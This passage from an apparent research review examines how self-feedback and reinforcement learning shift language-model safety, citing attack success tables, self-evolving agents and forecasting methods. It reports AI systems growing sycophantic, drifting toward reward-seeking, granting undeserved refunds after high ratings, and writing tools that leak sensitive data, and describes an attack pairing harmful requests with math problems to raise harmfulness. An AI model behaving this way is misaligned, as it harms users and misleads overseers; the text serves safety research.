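But errors that follow a pattern don't cancel out. When Wilson and colleagues flipped 20% of the correct grades at random, the update kept its expected direction. When they flipped the same share by a rule that favoured certain answer lengths, the update's similarity to the correct direction fell from about 1 to 0.29, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Their training runs were short and covered only one model, and training on true answers still gave better results in the end.

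This causes a problem for safety because refusals to different prompts are much alike, while wrong answers to different algebra problems have little in common. Rewards for refusing on different prompts should therefore reinforce one another and make the model refuse more often, even on prompts where refusal would have lost the vote. Rewarding compliance may also make the model comply more on other prompts, though probably to a lesser extent if harmful answers differ more from one another than refusals do.

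### Harmful prompts mixed into mathematics training

Khattar and colleagues tested how majority voting affects refusals. They trained five small models on a mix of harmful prompts and problems from the AMC, a mathematics competition. The mix included about 50 harmful prompts, 60% as many as there were mathematics problems. Each training step used 8 prompts, with no penalty for moving away from the original model.

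They repeated this with three sets of harmful prompts: JailbreakV-28k, WildJailbreak, and Llama Artifacts, which other researchers had tuned to get past Llama-3-8B's refusals. The table shows the attack success rate (the share of harmful prompts that a model answers harmfully) before and after 250 training steps. The test prompts came from the same set as the training prompts, but the models had not trained on them.

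| Model | JailbreakV-28k | WildJailbreak | Llama Artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 27% → 5% | 41% → 3% | 74% → 0% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 22% → 10% | 36% → 2% | 82% → 94% |
| Llama 1B | 9% → 2% | 6% → 1% | 18% → 0% |
| Llama 3B | 5% → 1% | 35% → 16% | 8% → 0% |
| Llama 8B | 1% → 1% | 3% → 0% | 90% → 88% |

Khattar and colleagues conclude that training reinforces whichever behaviour dominates. The table supports this where safe behaviour dominated at the start. Of the twelve rates that began below 50%, eleven fell and one stayed at 1%. But only three rates began above 50%, and only one of those rose, from 82% to 94%. The other two fell, one slightly, from 90% to 88%, and the other from 74% to 0%.

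A simple drift toward refusal fits these results slightly better than amplification around a neutral point of 50%. Drift predicts that every rate will fall, and 13 of the 15 did. Amplification predicts the direction correctly in 12. The evidence that majority voting can make a harmful leaning worse therefore comes from one model on one set of prompts.

That result is probably not just noise, because the paper gives the same model's starting rate on Llama Artifacts as 76%, 78% and 82% in different places, and 94% is well above all three. Some of the other changes are less certain. Before any training, Llama 1B's rate on Llama Artifacts is 18% in one table and 0% in another, and its rate on WildJailbreak is 6% in one and 20% in the other. Since the starting rate can vary that much, we shouldn't read much into its falls from 18% to 0% and from 6% to 1%, and we should read even less into Llama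 8B's fall from 90% to 88%.

The researchers also trained the models on mathematics alone, which changed 14 of the 15 rates by at most 6 points, so most of the large falls depended on training with harmful prompts. The exception was Llama 3B's rate on WildJailbreak, which fell from 35% to 5% with mathematics alone but only to 16% when harmful prompts were included, so voting on harmful prompts doesn't explain that improvement.

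Another test links the change more directly to the votes. When the researchers gave a reward only when the winning label was a number, Qwen 0.5B's attack success rate on JailbreakV-28k no longer fell. The paper also shows that an attacker can use this kind of training to make models more harmful. Mixing in harmless instructions also raised attack success rates, so this can happen without harmful intent.

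### The commonest label and the commonest behaviour

Khattar and colleagues noticed that refusals increased much more than compliance did. They say this happened because the program counts votes using only the last word or word fragment of each answer, which groups refusals together but splits harmful answers into separate groups. This could also explain the drop from 74% to 0%.

Suppose 47 of a model's 64 answers to a prompt are harmful and 17 are refusals. The refusals all end in "comply", while the harmful answers split 16, 16 and 15 among three other endings. Refusal wins with 27% of the vote, so each refusal gets a GRPO score of +1.66 and each harmful answer gets −0.60.

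More generally, let refusals be a share r of the answers and let the harmful ones divide equally among k endings. Each harmful ending has a share of (1 − r)/k, so refusal leads when

r > (1 − r)/k, which is the same as r > 1/(k + 1)

With one harmful ending, refusal needs more than half of the votes. With three, it needs more than a quarter. Qwen 0.5B answered 74% of the Llama Artifacts prompts harmfully, and the remaining 26% is enough for refusal to win when there are three harmful endings.

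This is only an illustration. The program holds a separate vote on each prompt, while 74% is an average over prompts, and some of the other 26% may have been harmless nonsense instead of refusals. With 64 votes, chance often erases a lead of one or two points. It is also easy to choose a value of k that fits after the fact. With four endings, refusal would win with more than 20% of the answers, which would also explain why Qwen 1.5B, with only 18% of its answers harmless, moved in the opposite direction, but nobody measured how many endings there were.

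Shared weights are another possible explanation. Suppose a model answers seven prompts harmfully 99% of the time and three prompts harmfully 15% of the time, so that 74% of its answers are harmful overall. By the formula for the expected push, the seven prompts together push toward compliance with a strength of only 0.07, because their answers are almost unanimous. The other three push toward refusal with a strength of 0.38. If the pushes carry over between prompts, the model starts to refuse more, even though most of its answers are harmful and no labels are split. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, brings the two strengths proportionally closer, to 0.70 and 1.07, but the push toward refusal is still stronger.

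An experiment could separate the two explanations. A classifier could mark each answer as a refusal or compliance, and the program could count those marks instead of the last words. Qwen 0.5B should then become more harmful if split labels caused the drop, but should still become safer if uneven prompts caused it.

In some preliminary runs, Khattar and colleagues instead had the program use a number as the label if it found one in the answer, and otherwise leave the label blank. Attack success fell further in some of these runs, though not consistently across models and prompt sets. This was surprising, because a refusal and a harmful paragraph would both get a blank label, which should stop the vote from favouring refusals. One possible reason for the fall is that harmful instructions often come as numbered steps, while refusals rarely contain numbers, so blank labels would still go mostly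 to refusals.

Two developers could therefore train the same model on the same prompts and push it in opposite directions if one determines the most common answer by counting the last words of responses and the other by counting refusals.

### The cost in mathematics

The models trained on harmful prompts improved less at mathematics, or got worse. The table shows the percentage of AMC problems they answered correctly.

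| Model | Before training | Mathematics only | With JailbreakV-28k | With WildJailbreak | With Llama Artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 8.0 | 14.8 | 10.7 | 13.0 | 13.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 24.0 | 37.7 | 35.0 | 32.3 | 36.0 |
| Llama 1B | 6.2 | 10.8 | 6.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3B | 22.0 | 31.5 | 18.1 | 20.5 | 21.7 |
| Llama 8B | 6.5 | 14.0 | 9.0 | 6.2 | 0.0 |

The loss ranged from 1.5 to 14 points compared with training on mathematics alone. Both Qwen models still finished above their starting scores, but the Llama models finished below theirs in eight of nine runs, once by only a tenth of a point.

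Part of the loss may come from training on fewer mathematics problems. The researchers ran the mixed training for 350 steps instead of 250 to make up for the extra prompts. But only 62.5% of the mix was mathematics, so the models trained on about as many mathematics problems as in 219 steps of ordinary training. The comparison is also uncertain for Llama 8B, whose score after training on mathematics alone is 14.0% in one table and 11.0% in another. Neither the smaller number of problems nor this discrepancy can explain a fall to zero.

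The training logs suggest a better explanation. The models began to reuse stock phrases on unrelated problems. Llama 1B, for example, often wrote "This is a classic problem, and the answer is 0." Khattar and colleagues attribute this to a collapse in the variety of the models' answers. Majority voting rewards agreement among a model's answers, and they agree completely when the model gives the same reply to every problem.

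This also makes some of the safety gains harder to interpret. Llama 1B's attack success rate fell to 1% with WildJailbreak in the mix and to 0% with Llama Artifacts, but its mathematics score fell to 1.2% in both cases, so the model may have collapsed instead of learning to refuse.

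## When a safe model becomes less safe: traits that change because something else is rewarded

When Khattar and colleagues mixed harmful prompts into majority-vote training, most of their models became safer. When they mixed in harmless prompts instead, all five became less safe. These models had resisted most harmful requests at the start, so a vote that only amplified their leanings should have made them resist more.

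### Fifty harmless instructions

The harmless prompts were 50 instructions from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts for training chatbots. The researchers added them to the same competition math problems and again rewarded each model for its most common answer. The reward came only from the model's own votes, so this is self-feedback in the strict sense. The table shows attack success rates on JailbreakV-28k, with math-only training as the control.

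| Model | Before training | After mathematics alone | After mathematics and harmless instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 27% | 24% | 38% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 22% | 21% | 25% |
| Llama 1B | 9% | 7% | 22% |
| Llama 3B | 4–5% | 4% | 20% |
| Llama 8B | 1% | 1% | 3% |

With the neutral point at 50%, all five models moved toward it, so none passes the sign test. Khattar and colleagues call this "harmfulness amplification", the same term they use when an already harmful leaning grows, even though the leanings in this table shrank.

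Some of these rises may be noise. Qwen 1.5B's rate varied between 21% and 25% during training on mathematics alone, so a final rate of 25% is weak evidence of a rise, and Llama 8B's rate rose only two points. The rises of 11, 13 and 16 points in the other three models are much harder to dismiss as noise. Training on mathematics is unlikely to be the cause, because none of these rates rose in the control.

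Khattar and colleagues argue that the vote rewarded the models for following instructions, and that this made them follow harmful instructions too. But they didn't measure whether the models got better at following instructions. The vote was also based only on last words, so it had little to do with how well a model had written, say, a thank-you note.

Another difficulty is that training compares answers only with others to the same prompt, so if every answer to the thank-you prompt complies, the reward can't favour compliance itself. The explanation works only if the higher-scoring answers differ in some other way, perhaps by getting straight to the point, and that habit also makes harmful answers more likely.

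An attacker can create such a link on purpose. Khattar and colleagues wrote prompts that paired a harmful request with a math problem and told the model it would get no reward unless it answered both. Rewarding the math answer by vote could then also reinforce the harmful answer. Llama 8B's attack success rate on ordinary JailbreakV-28k prompts rose from 1% to 45%, and its math score fell to 3.3%. The effect depended on which harmful requests were used. With a different set, Llama 8B's attack success rate rose for the first 100 steps and then returned to its starting level.

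### Agents that learn from their own work

An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps. Some agents also learn from their own work. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured how this affects their safety.

They first tested models trained with Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model invents coding problems and then solves them. A computer runs the code to check the answers, so the reward comes partly from outside the model. The table shows how often four models gave safe answers on three collections of harmful requests, and how often the two coding models refused to write malicious software.

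| Model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | Refusals to write malicious software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, 7B | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | not tested |
| General, 14B | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | not tested |
| Coding, 7B | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Coding, 14B | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

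All 12 safe rates started above 50% and fell, which is the opposite of amplification. The two refusal rates started below 50% and also fell, which counts as amplification. A drift toward compliance explains both results, but anyone who tested only malicious software would have concluded that training had exaggerated an existing leaning toward compliance.

Part of the fall in the safe rates could come from greater skill, if the judges had earlier rated some harmful answers safe because they were too clumsy to be useful. Skill can't explain the fall in refusals, because the researchers counted only replies that clearly declined. The problems the models invented contained nothing explicitly harmful. When Shao and colleagues ran the training themselves and tested the models every ten steps, safety declined gradually. Extra safety training afterwards raised the 7B general model's HarmBench score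 from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original 64.0%.

Safety can also fall while the weights stay fixed. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through 50 software problems three times and wrote down strategies for later use. With these notes in its prompt, its refusal rate on requests for malicious software fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The remaining quarter of its replies counted as neither refusals nor successful attacks. But the prompt with the notes was much longer and encouraged the model to use past successes to complete the task. Without a control using equally long but irrelevant notes, it is unclear how much the content of the notes mattered. Telling the agent to treat the notes only as a reference brought refusals back up to 66.9%.

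A simulated customer-service agent changed more suddenly. It stored ratings from simulated customers and consulted them when handling new requests. Its behaviour was stable for about 50 rounds, until it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to favour refunds whether or not the customer deserved one. The researchers tested it on only ten requests at a time, so the timing is more informative than the exact rates.

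In another experiment, a program searched for the arrangement of several model calls that scored best on coding tests. The winning arrangement had the model write three solutions, then combine them or choose among them. The rate at which it refused to write malicious software fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. Shao and colleagues found that the last step could favour a more detailed solution even when it was more harmful.

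A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose each attempt refuses 36.3% of the time, independently of the others, and the last step picks working code whenever there is any. The system then refuses only when all three attempts do:

0.363³ ≈ 4.8%

That is close to the measured 5.6%. A majority vote over the same three attempts would have refused about 30% of the time. The real attempts were probably less independent than this calculation assumes, because the researchers sampled at a low temperature, but preferring detail can still remove refusals much faster than preferring the most common answer.

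### Comparing an agent with a copy that didn't learn

A fall in safety after learning could still be due to chance or to the choice of test. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tried to rule this out by pairing each learning agent with a copy that couldn't update itself. The agents worked as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's emails, calendar, health records and finances. Their weights stayed fixed, but the learning agents could revise their operating instructions, memory or tools after each task. The researchers then stopped these updates and gave both agents in each pair new tasks that they could complete safely.

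Across all the candidate safety tests, including those the researchers rejected, the learning agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and their copies failed 833 (24%). On the tests the researchers kept, the learning agents failed 316 of 720 and their copies failed none. This larger gap is less striking because the researchers had chosen tests that the copies passed, and had repeatedly rewritten the tests to find cases where only the learning agent failed.

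The eight-point gap is a better estimate of the effect's size, but it is probably still too large because the search favoured tests that showed the effect. Many of the candidates were also rewordings of one another, so they provide less independent evidence than 3,435 separate tests would.

The harmful updates tended to be shortcuts that had worked earlier. One agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only when asked to, which was convenient for the original task but dangerous when the agent reused the tool elsewhere. A judge model decided whether each failure resulted from earlier learning. Das and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison lets them attribute failures only to the learning process as a whole. To attribute a failure to a particular update, they would need a copy of the agent that differed only in that update.

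Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, judged whether the agents had completed each task and gave them feedback on it. So the experiment used self-feedback when Kimi was also the agent, and outside feedback when the agent was Grok 4.3 or GPT 5.6 Luna. Kimi's agents failed most often, on 61% of the selected tests, compared with 41% for Grok and 30% for Luna. But the models differ in many other ways, so these failure rates can't show that self-feedback is more dangerous.

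### The Price equation

Breeders have long known that selecting for one trait can change others. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, argue that something similar happens to language models. They use the term *trait hitchhiking* for cases where a behaviour that the reward does not target rises or falls because it is correlated with what is rewarded.

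To describe it, they derive the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to track how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Each possible output has a trait score s, such as 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not. Let P and P′ be the output's probability before and after a training step. The ratio ω = P′/P measures how much more or less likely the step made that output.

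The trait's level is its average score, Σ P × s. After the step, it is

Σ P′ × s = Σ P × ω × s

The new probabilities have to add up to 1, so the average of ω under the old probabilities is also 1. Subtracting the old level from the new one therefore gives

change in level = average of (ω × s) − (average of ω) × (average of s) = Cov(ω, s)

The right-hand side is the covariance between the trait and the change in probability. It is positive if outputs with the trait gained probability on average, and negative if they lost it.

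The full equation has a second term for cases where the score of the same output changes between steps. The score can change when researchers measure a trait from the model's internal activity, but not when they measure it from the text, because a harmful answer is equally harmful whichever version of the model wrote it.

Suppose a user asks a model how to read a partner's private messages, and the model has four possible replies. Training on ordinary instructions rewarded detailed, direct answers, and the model's preference for such answers has carried over to this request as follows.

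| Reply | Harmful? | Before | ω | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-line refusal | 0 | 40% | 0.8 | 32% |
| Refusal with advice about talking to the partner | 0 | 30% | 0.9 | 27% |
| Vague tips | 1 | 20% | 1.3 | 26% |
| Full instructions | 1 | 10% | 1.5 | 15% |

The average of ω × s is 0.26 + 0.15 = 0.41, and subtracting the starting level of 0.30 gives a covariance of +0.11. Refusals fall from 70% to 59%, even though they were the majority and nobody rewarded harm. If the next step multiplies the probabilities by the same factors and rescales them to sum to 1, harmful replies reach 53%.

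Rewarding something else can change a trait only if the trait varies across the model's outputs. If none of the outputs are harmful, or all of them are, the covariance between harmfulness and reward is zero. Moscovici and colleagues similarly concluded that human groups need some difference of opinion to polarize.

The equation holds whatever caused the probabilities to change, provided training only reweights outputs that were already possible. It doesn't explain why detailed answers gained probability or why harmful answers tended to be detailed.

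### Rewarding correct answers and getting sycophancy

Soubki and colleagues tested the idea on arithmetic. They trained a small Qwen model on four-option multiple-choice questions with a hint from a user, such as "My guess is B." The model earned a reward only for choosing the right answer, so the feedback came from outside the model. The hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition, and one condition had no hints. The researchers ran each condition three times.

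They measured sycophancy by asking each of 512 questions twice, with a different wrong hint each time. The score is how often the model picks a particular wrong answer when the hint recommends it, minus how often it picks that answer when the hint recommends the other wrong one. A model that ignores hints scores 0, and one that always copies them scores 1.

When the hint was right 50% of the time, one of the three runs produced a model that followed almost every wrong hint. At 75% and at 90%, two of the three runs did. With hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no hints, the measure of following wrong hints ended near zero. This makes sense because a model that hasn't yet learned arithmetic can earn a reward on a quarter of the questions by guessing, so copying the hint helps only if the hint is right more than 25% of the time.

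To apply the equation, the researchers sampled answers before each of the 100 updates and checked how much the update changed each answer's probability. They calculated a covariance for each of the two wrong hints, took the difference, and summed the differences over all updates. Averaged over the three runs, the result was within 0.016 of the measured change in every condition.

The equation is exact, so the close match shows only that about a thousand answers per hint and update are enough to estimate the covariance. It doesn't show that the researchers have found the cause of sycophancy. They also need the updated model to calculate ω, and they describe the method as accounting rather than forecasting.

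It is also debatable whether this sycophancy is a hitchhiker, because copying a good hint does produce right answers, whereas floppy ears did nothing to make a fox tame. A simulation in the same paper gives a clearer example of hitchhiking. Each of 512 prompts had 16 possible answers with a hidden quality that determined their chance of a reward, and some answers carried a mark that had no effect on that chance. The mark spread when it was more common among good answers and became rarer when it was more common among bad ones, even though the rewards were identical.

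### When a rarer style wins

External rewards can also make a model settle on one way of answering. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on several collections of solved mathematics problems, each with solutions in a recognizable format, such as a particular style of computer code or plain English. They then trained the models on school mathematics using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The models quickly began writing nearly all their solutions in one format.

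The format that came to dominate wasn't always the most common one at the start. One model began with 62% of its answers in one code format and 28% in another, and ended up using the second almost exclusively. The paper's subtitle says that reinforcement learning "amplifies behaviors learned in pretraining", which is true in that the model already used the second format before reinforcement learning. But the format's share crossed the neutral point of 50%, so this isn't amplification under the sign test.

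In most of the experiments, the model settled on the format in which it had been most accurate. That fits the covariance account, because a format that produces more right answers earns more rewards. But when the researchers doubled the amount of the more common format in the original training data, the model settled on that format even though its answers in it were less accurate at the start, and its overall accuracy fell. The outcome also depended on model size, with larger models tending to settle on plain English where smaller ones had settled on code. So a trait's link with the reward at the start of training doesn't always determine whether the trait becomes more or less common.

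The variety of training tasks may also affect which traits spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what will earn a reward and does that.

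Simple arithmetic shows why training in varied environments could help a general strategy. Suppose a trick that works in only one environment starts out 100 times as likely as a strategy that works in all of them, and each rewarded use makes either one 1% more likely relative to the alternatives. After 1,000 updates in a single environment, both have grown by the same factor, so the trick is still 100 times as likely. If the 1,000 updates are spread evenly over 100 environments, only 10 of them reinforce the trick, while all 1,000 reinforce the general strategy, which ends up about 190 times as likely as the trick.

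*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy mathematical model. The less likely reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before it dominates, but enough variety can make up for a very low starting probability. Its author presents this as a hypothesis about real models.

This work is about reinforcement learning in general, but its argument may extend to self-feedback. Llama 1B's stock replies to unrelated mathematics problems could be a general strategy of this kind, since they can win the vote on any problem.

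### Polarization as a special case

The covariance account also covers polarization. Suppose a program takes a majority vote over the four replies about the private messages, counting only whether each one refuses. Refusals win with 70% of the answers. If the update raises them to 77%, their ω is 1.1, and harmful replies fall from 30% to 23%. The covariance between harm and ω is now −0.07, whereas it was +0.11 when training favoured detail. The model and its leaning are the same in both cases, and only what training favours has changed.

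Amplification therefore occurs when training favours a behaviour because it is common. Exact copying gives every output an ω of 1, so the covariance is zero and nothing changes. The votes in Khattar and colleagues' harmful-prompt experiments may be an intermediate case. If refusals won because they tended to end alike, the votes rewarded similar endings, which have little to do with safety, and the models became safer as a side effect.

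The algebra also works when the weights stay fixed, if ω is the ratio of an output's probability with some added text to its probability without it. For the coding agent with notes in its prompt, the average ω is 54.4/99.4, or about 0.55, for refusals and 45.6/0.6, or 76, for all other replies. But the test had 160 prompts, so the 0.6% is a single reply. Samples of the original agent's behaviour could not have given a reliable estimate of the covariance, because they would have included almost none of the replies that later made up nearly half the total.

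But no result could contradict the Price equation, so it can't replace the polarization account. Under the polarization account, the covariance should have the same sign as the model's initial leaning, which can be tested. This holds for a vote that counts the behaviour itself on a single prompt. It failed when Khattar and colleagues added harmless instructions, and in most tests of models that invented their own coding problems.

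The two processes could also combine. After two steps of training that favours detail, the model in the example gives harmful replies 53% of the time. If a developer then uses a program to count refusals and harmful replies, and rewards whichever is more common, the vote will tend to make the model more harmful, although it would have made the model safer two steps earlier.

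## Forecasting the direction before the loop is run

Psychologists use the average opinion of a group's members before a discussion to forecast which way the group will shift. A developer would like to forecast how a model will shift before paying for a training run that might make it more harmful. That forecast can use only the starting model, the prompts and the rules of the loop.

### Predicting from a sample of answers

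The average disposition is the easiest predictor to measure, since it takes only a few answers per prompt. But it would have predicted a rise in Qwen 0.5B's rate of harmful answers, which instead fell from 74% to zero.

A behaviour's starting rate may predict the size of its change better than the direction. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked how likely models were to name particular animals during training on data that favoured none of those animals. The more likely a model was to name an animal at the start, the more that probability fluctuated, with a correlation of 0.83 when the training data were written-out reasoning and 0.87 when they were number sequences. But some probabilities rose and others fell. Part of the correlation is arithmetic, because doubling a probability of 10% adds ten percentage points, while doubling 1% adds only one.

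When the feedback is a vote, the majority answer on each prompt is a better predictor, but identifying it takes many more answers. If a model refuses a request 55% of the time, a sample of 64 answers will lack a majority of refusals about a quarter of the time. A forecaster can be confident about prompts where one answer is much more common and should give close to even odds on the rest.

The forecaster also has to label and count answers the way the program does. In the earlier example of split votes, 47 of 64 answers were harmful, but the 17 refusals won because they all ended in the same word. Running the program's labelling rule on the sampled answers would reveal this before training and take almost no compute.

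A more general predictor is the covariance between the reward and the trait. The Price equation, as Soubki and colleagues use it, needs the updated model, but a forecaster can substitute the reward that each sampled answer would earn. Score each of the 64 answers 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not, and take the average of reward × harm minus the product of the two averages:

- If the program counts last words, only the 17 refusals earn a reward, and the covariance is 0 − (17/64) × (47/64) = −0.20.
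- If it counts refusals and harmful answers, the 47 harmful answers earn the reward, and the covariance is 47/64 − (47/64)² = +0.20.

The same answers therefore give opposite forecasts under the two counting rules. This predictor also works for rewards that involve no vote, such as a model's grades for its own answers. Its main assumption is that the higher an answer's reward, the more training raises its probability. This is only roughly true and becomes less reliable as the model changes.

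None of these predictors covers behaviour on prompts outside the training set. When Khattar and colleagues added 50 harmless instructions to the mathematics problems, presumably almost none of the answers to those instructions were harmful. The covariance between reward and harm would therefore have been about zero, so the forecast would have been no change. Yet three of the five models became clearly more likely to answer harmful requests.

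### Predicting effects on other behaviour

*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) measured how training a model for one trait changes others. Across three models, the researchers strengthened one of 24 traits at a time, such as cooperation, narcissism or compliance with harmful requests, and measured the rest. Their training methods included fine-tuning on 50 examples and reinforcement learning with rewards from a separate judge model.

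Results from the same fine-tuning on the other two models best predicted how a model's other traits would change. Their rank correlation with the measured changes was 0.71, where 1 means the predicted order is exactly right. Instructing the model to show the trait, without any training, gave 0.58. Claude Opus 5.5, predicting the changes from descriptions of the experiment, reached about 0.35. When the three models forecast the effects of their own training, they got the direction right 60% of the time.

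For reinforcement learning, results from other models were again the best predictor, at 0.63. The effects of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning correlated at only 0.42, so an imitation loop is a poor predictor of a selection loop. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination once and used an outside judge, so their figures may not apply to self-feedback.

Some side effects were hard to predict. Fine-tuning for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 standard deviations, although cooperative people tend to be less harmful. A small pilot run would catch such surprises more reliably than reasoning from the names of the traits. But even closely related models can differ: Qwen 0.5B and Qwen 1.5B moved in opposite directions on the same set of requests.

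A developer can pilot a text loop by running it for a few rounds on a sample of prompts. In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) used three rounds of self-revision on 18 tasks to set alarm thresholds for longer runs of up to 20 rounds. Their index combines changes in meaning, wording, structure and the overall distribution of outputs. It can show that the text has changed a lot, but a developer would still have to score the behaviour itself to learn whether it had become safer.

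### Trait directions inside the model

Researchers can also look for a trait in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They instruct the model to show a trait such as flattery, then to suppress it, and subtract the average activations in the second case from those in the first. The difference is a *persona vector*, a direction in the activations that corresponds to more of the trait. Anthropic introduced the method in 2025. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), these vectors predicted and controlled the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning produced.

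To forecast the effect of a selection loop, a developer could compare the activations for answers that would earn a reward with those for answers that wouldn't. If the rewarded answers lie further along the harmful direction, the developer would predict that harm will increase. This is the same covariance, calculated with an internal measurement instead of a classifier's output. The internal measurement might detect differences in tone that a classifier misses.

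In an imitation loop, the training answers are a random sample of what the model already writes, so on average they don't differ from its usual output. The forecast is therefore "no change", which is right if the model copies perfectly but doesn't account for copying errors.

Later work suggests that the directions are fairly stable. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted them at different points in the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. Those extracted early in training still changed the finished chatbot's behaviour in the intended way, although the directions kept shifting for a while before settling.

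*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) examined a student model trained only on number sequences written by a teacher model that had been instructed to adopt a trait. The student's activations moved steadily toward the teacher's trait direction during the first 1,000 training steps, while in control runs their similarity to that direction stayed near 0.1. A developer who knows how the teacher's traits differ from the student's can therefore forecast where the student will go. A self-imitation loop with no special instructions offers no such difference, because teacher and student start out the same.

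Two other methods address narrower questions. *The Balloon Effect* (2026) ranks contexts by how likely a newly trained preference is to show up in them, based on how the starting model's activations in each context compare with those for the training prompt. This helps to forecast where a change will appear but not its direction. The method also averages over the five layers where fine-tuning stores the preference, so a forecaster would have to know which layers those are. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) uses activations from before fine-tuning to predict how aligned the answers to each question will be afterward, but fitting its statistical model requires results from completed runs.

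Some models don't express a trait when prompted to, so the standard method for extracting persona vectors finds no direction for it. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) got around this by using a vector from a related fine-tuned model. It leaves open whether its map of traits applies to other models, and whether the map stays accurate after further fine-tuning, which a forecast of many rounds would require.

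| Predictor | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Average disposition | A few answers per prompt | Votes that differ between prompts |
| Majority on each prompt | Dozens of answers per prompt | Near-ties, split labels, effects of other prompts |
| Commonest label | The same answers and the program's labelling rule | Near-ties, effects of other prompts |
| Covariance of reward and trait | A reward and a trait score for each answer | Traits that don't vary on the training prompts, later rounds |
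| Persona vector | Access to activations, and a model that will act out the trait | Copying errors, directions that change during training |
| Pilot on another model | A cheaper model and a short run | Models that respond differently |

### A race between two answers

The most exact forecast so far comes from Hwang and colleagues, who calculate the probability that majority-vote training will lock in each answer to a question. Even if the model initially chooses answer B slightly more often than D, training can still lock in D if D wins a few early votes.

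The outcome depends on how large B's lead is compared with the luck of the early votes. Hwang and colleagues measure the lead as the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. They prove that, for small training steps and with a separately adjustable score for each answer,

P(runner-up wins) = Φᶜ(initial gap / noise scale)

Here Φᶜ(x) is the chance that a draw from the standard normal distribution exceeds x. When the answers are tied, the gap is zero and each has a 50% chance. A runner-up with a 30% chance starts about 0.52 noise units behind. Doubling that gap to 1.05 units cuts the runner-up's chance to about 15%, and halving it to 0.26 raises the chance to about 40%.

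The noise scale is σ√η, where η is the effective step, or how far an update moves the gap, and σ measures the accumulated randomness in the votes. Quadrupling η doubles the noise scale, so the outcome depends more on chance when a developer trains in larger steps.

Suppose two leading answers share 80% of the probability, a third has 20%, and each step uses eight votes. Then σ is about 0.46. With η = 0.1, the noise scale is about 0.146, and a gap of 0.52 of these units corresponds to starting probabilities of 41.5% and 38.5%. If the leaders start at 50% and 30%, the gap is 3.5 units, and the runner-up's chance of winning is about 1 in 4,000.

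### Why the leader can be the underdog

This simple law failed badly in a real model. It treats each answer's score as separate, but all the scores depend on the same weights, so an update that makes one answer less probable also changes the other answers' scores.

Suppose A leads, B is close behind, and C is a distant third. C loses nearly every vote, so training keeps lowering its score. If A depends on many of the same weights as C, this lowers A's score too, while B is less affected. B can then overtake A even without chance variation in the votes. Training on the losing answers therefore means that A must start ahead of B by some margin to win, when otherwise any lead would be enough.

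Hwang and colleagues measure these connections before training by calculating how an update to each answer would move all the others. They then subtract the resulting shift from the gap:

P(runner-up wins) = Φᶜ((initial gap − shift) / noise scale)

In one worked case, the connections raise the runner-up's score three times as fast as the leader's when the two are tied. With η = 0.01, the two are equally likely to win if the leader starts at 41.7% and the runner-up at 38.3%. The simple law would give the runner-up about a 3% chance from there. The corrected law often makes the runner-up the favourite, which the simple law can never do.

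A forecaster who leaves out this shift will mistake many upsets for luck. The simple law fit the results only with a training step 12 to 40 times larger than the real one. The law also does worse as steps get smaller, because smaller steps reduce the effect of luck but not the shift.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Hwang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B on 500 exam questions each. Every question had ten options, and the model answered with a single letter. In the main experiments, each run trained the model on one question until one letter reached a probability of 95%.

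Before training, the researchers measured the connections between the ten letters and simulated each run 2,000 times. A letter's forecast probability was the share of simulations it won. They saved the forecasts, the success criteria and the code in advance, along with digital fingerprints that would reveal any later change.

They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. For comparison, they fitted a logistic model to the actual outcomes, using the initial gap, the largest probability and how spread out the probabilities were.

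| Model | Runs scored | Brier score of the forecast | Brier score of the logistic model | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2,002 | 0.149 | 0.224 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 917 | 0.143 | 0.227 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 418 | 0.117 | 0.183 | 1.56 |

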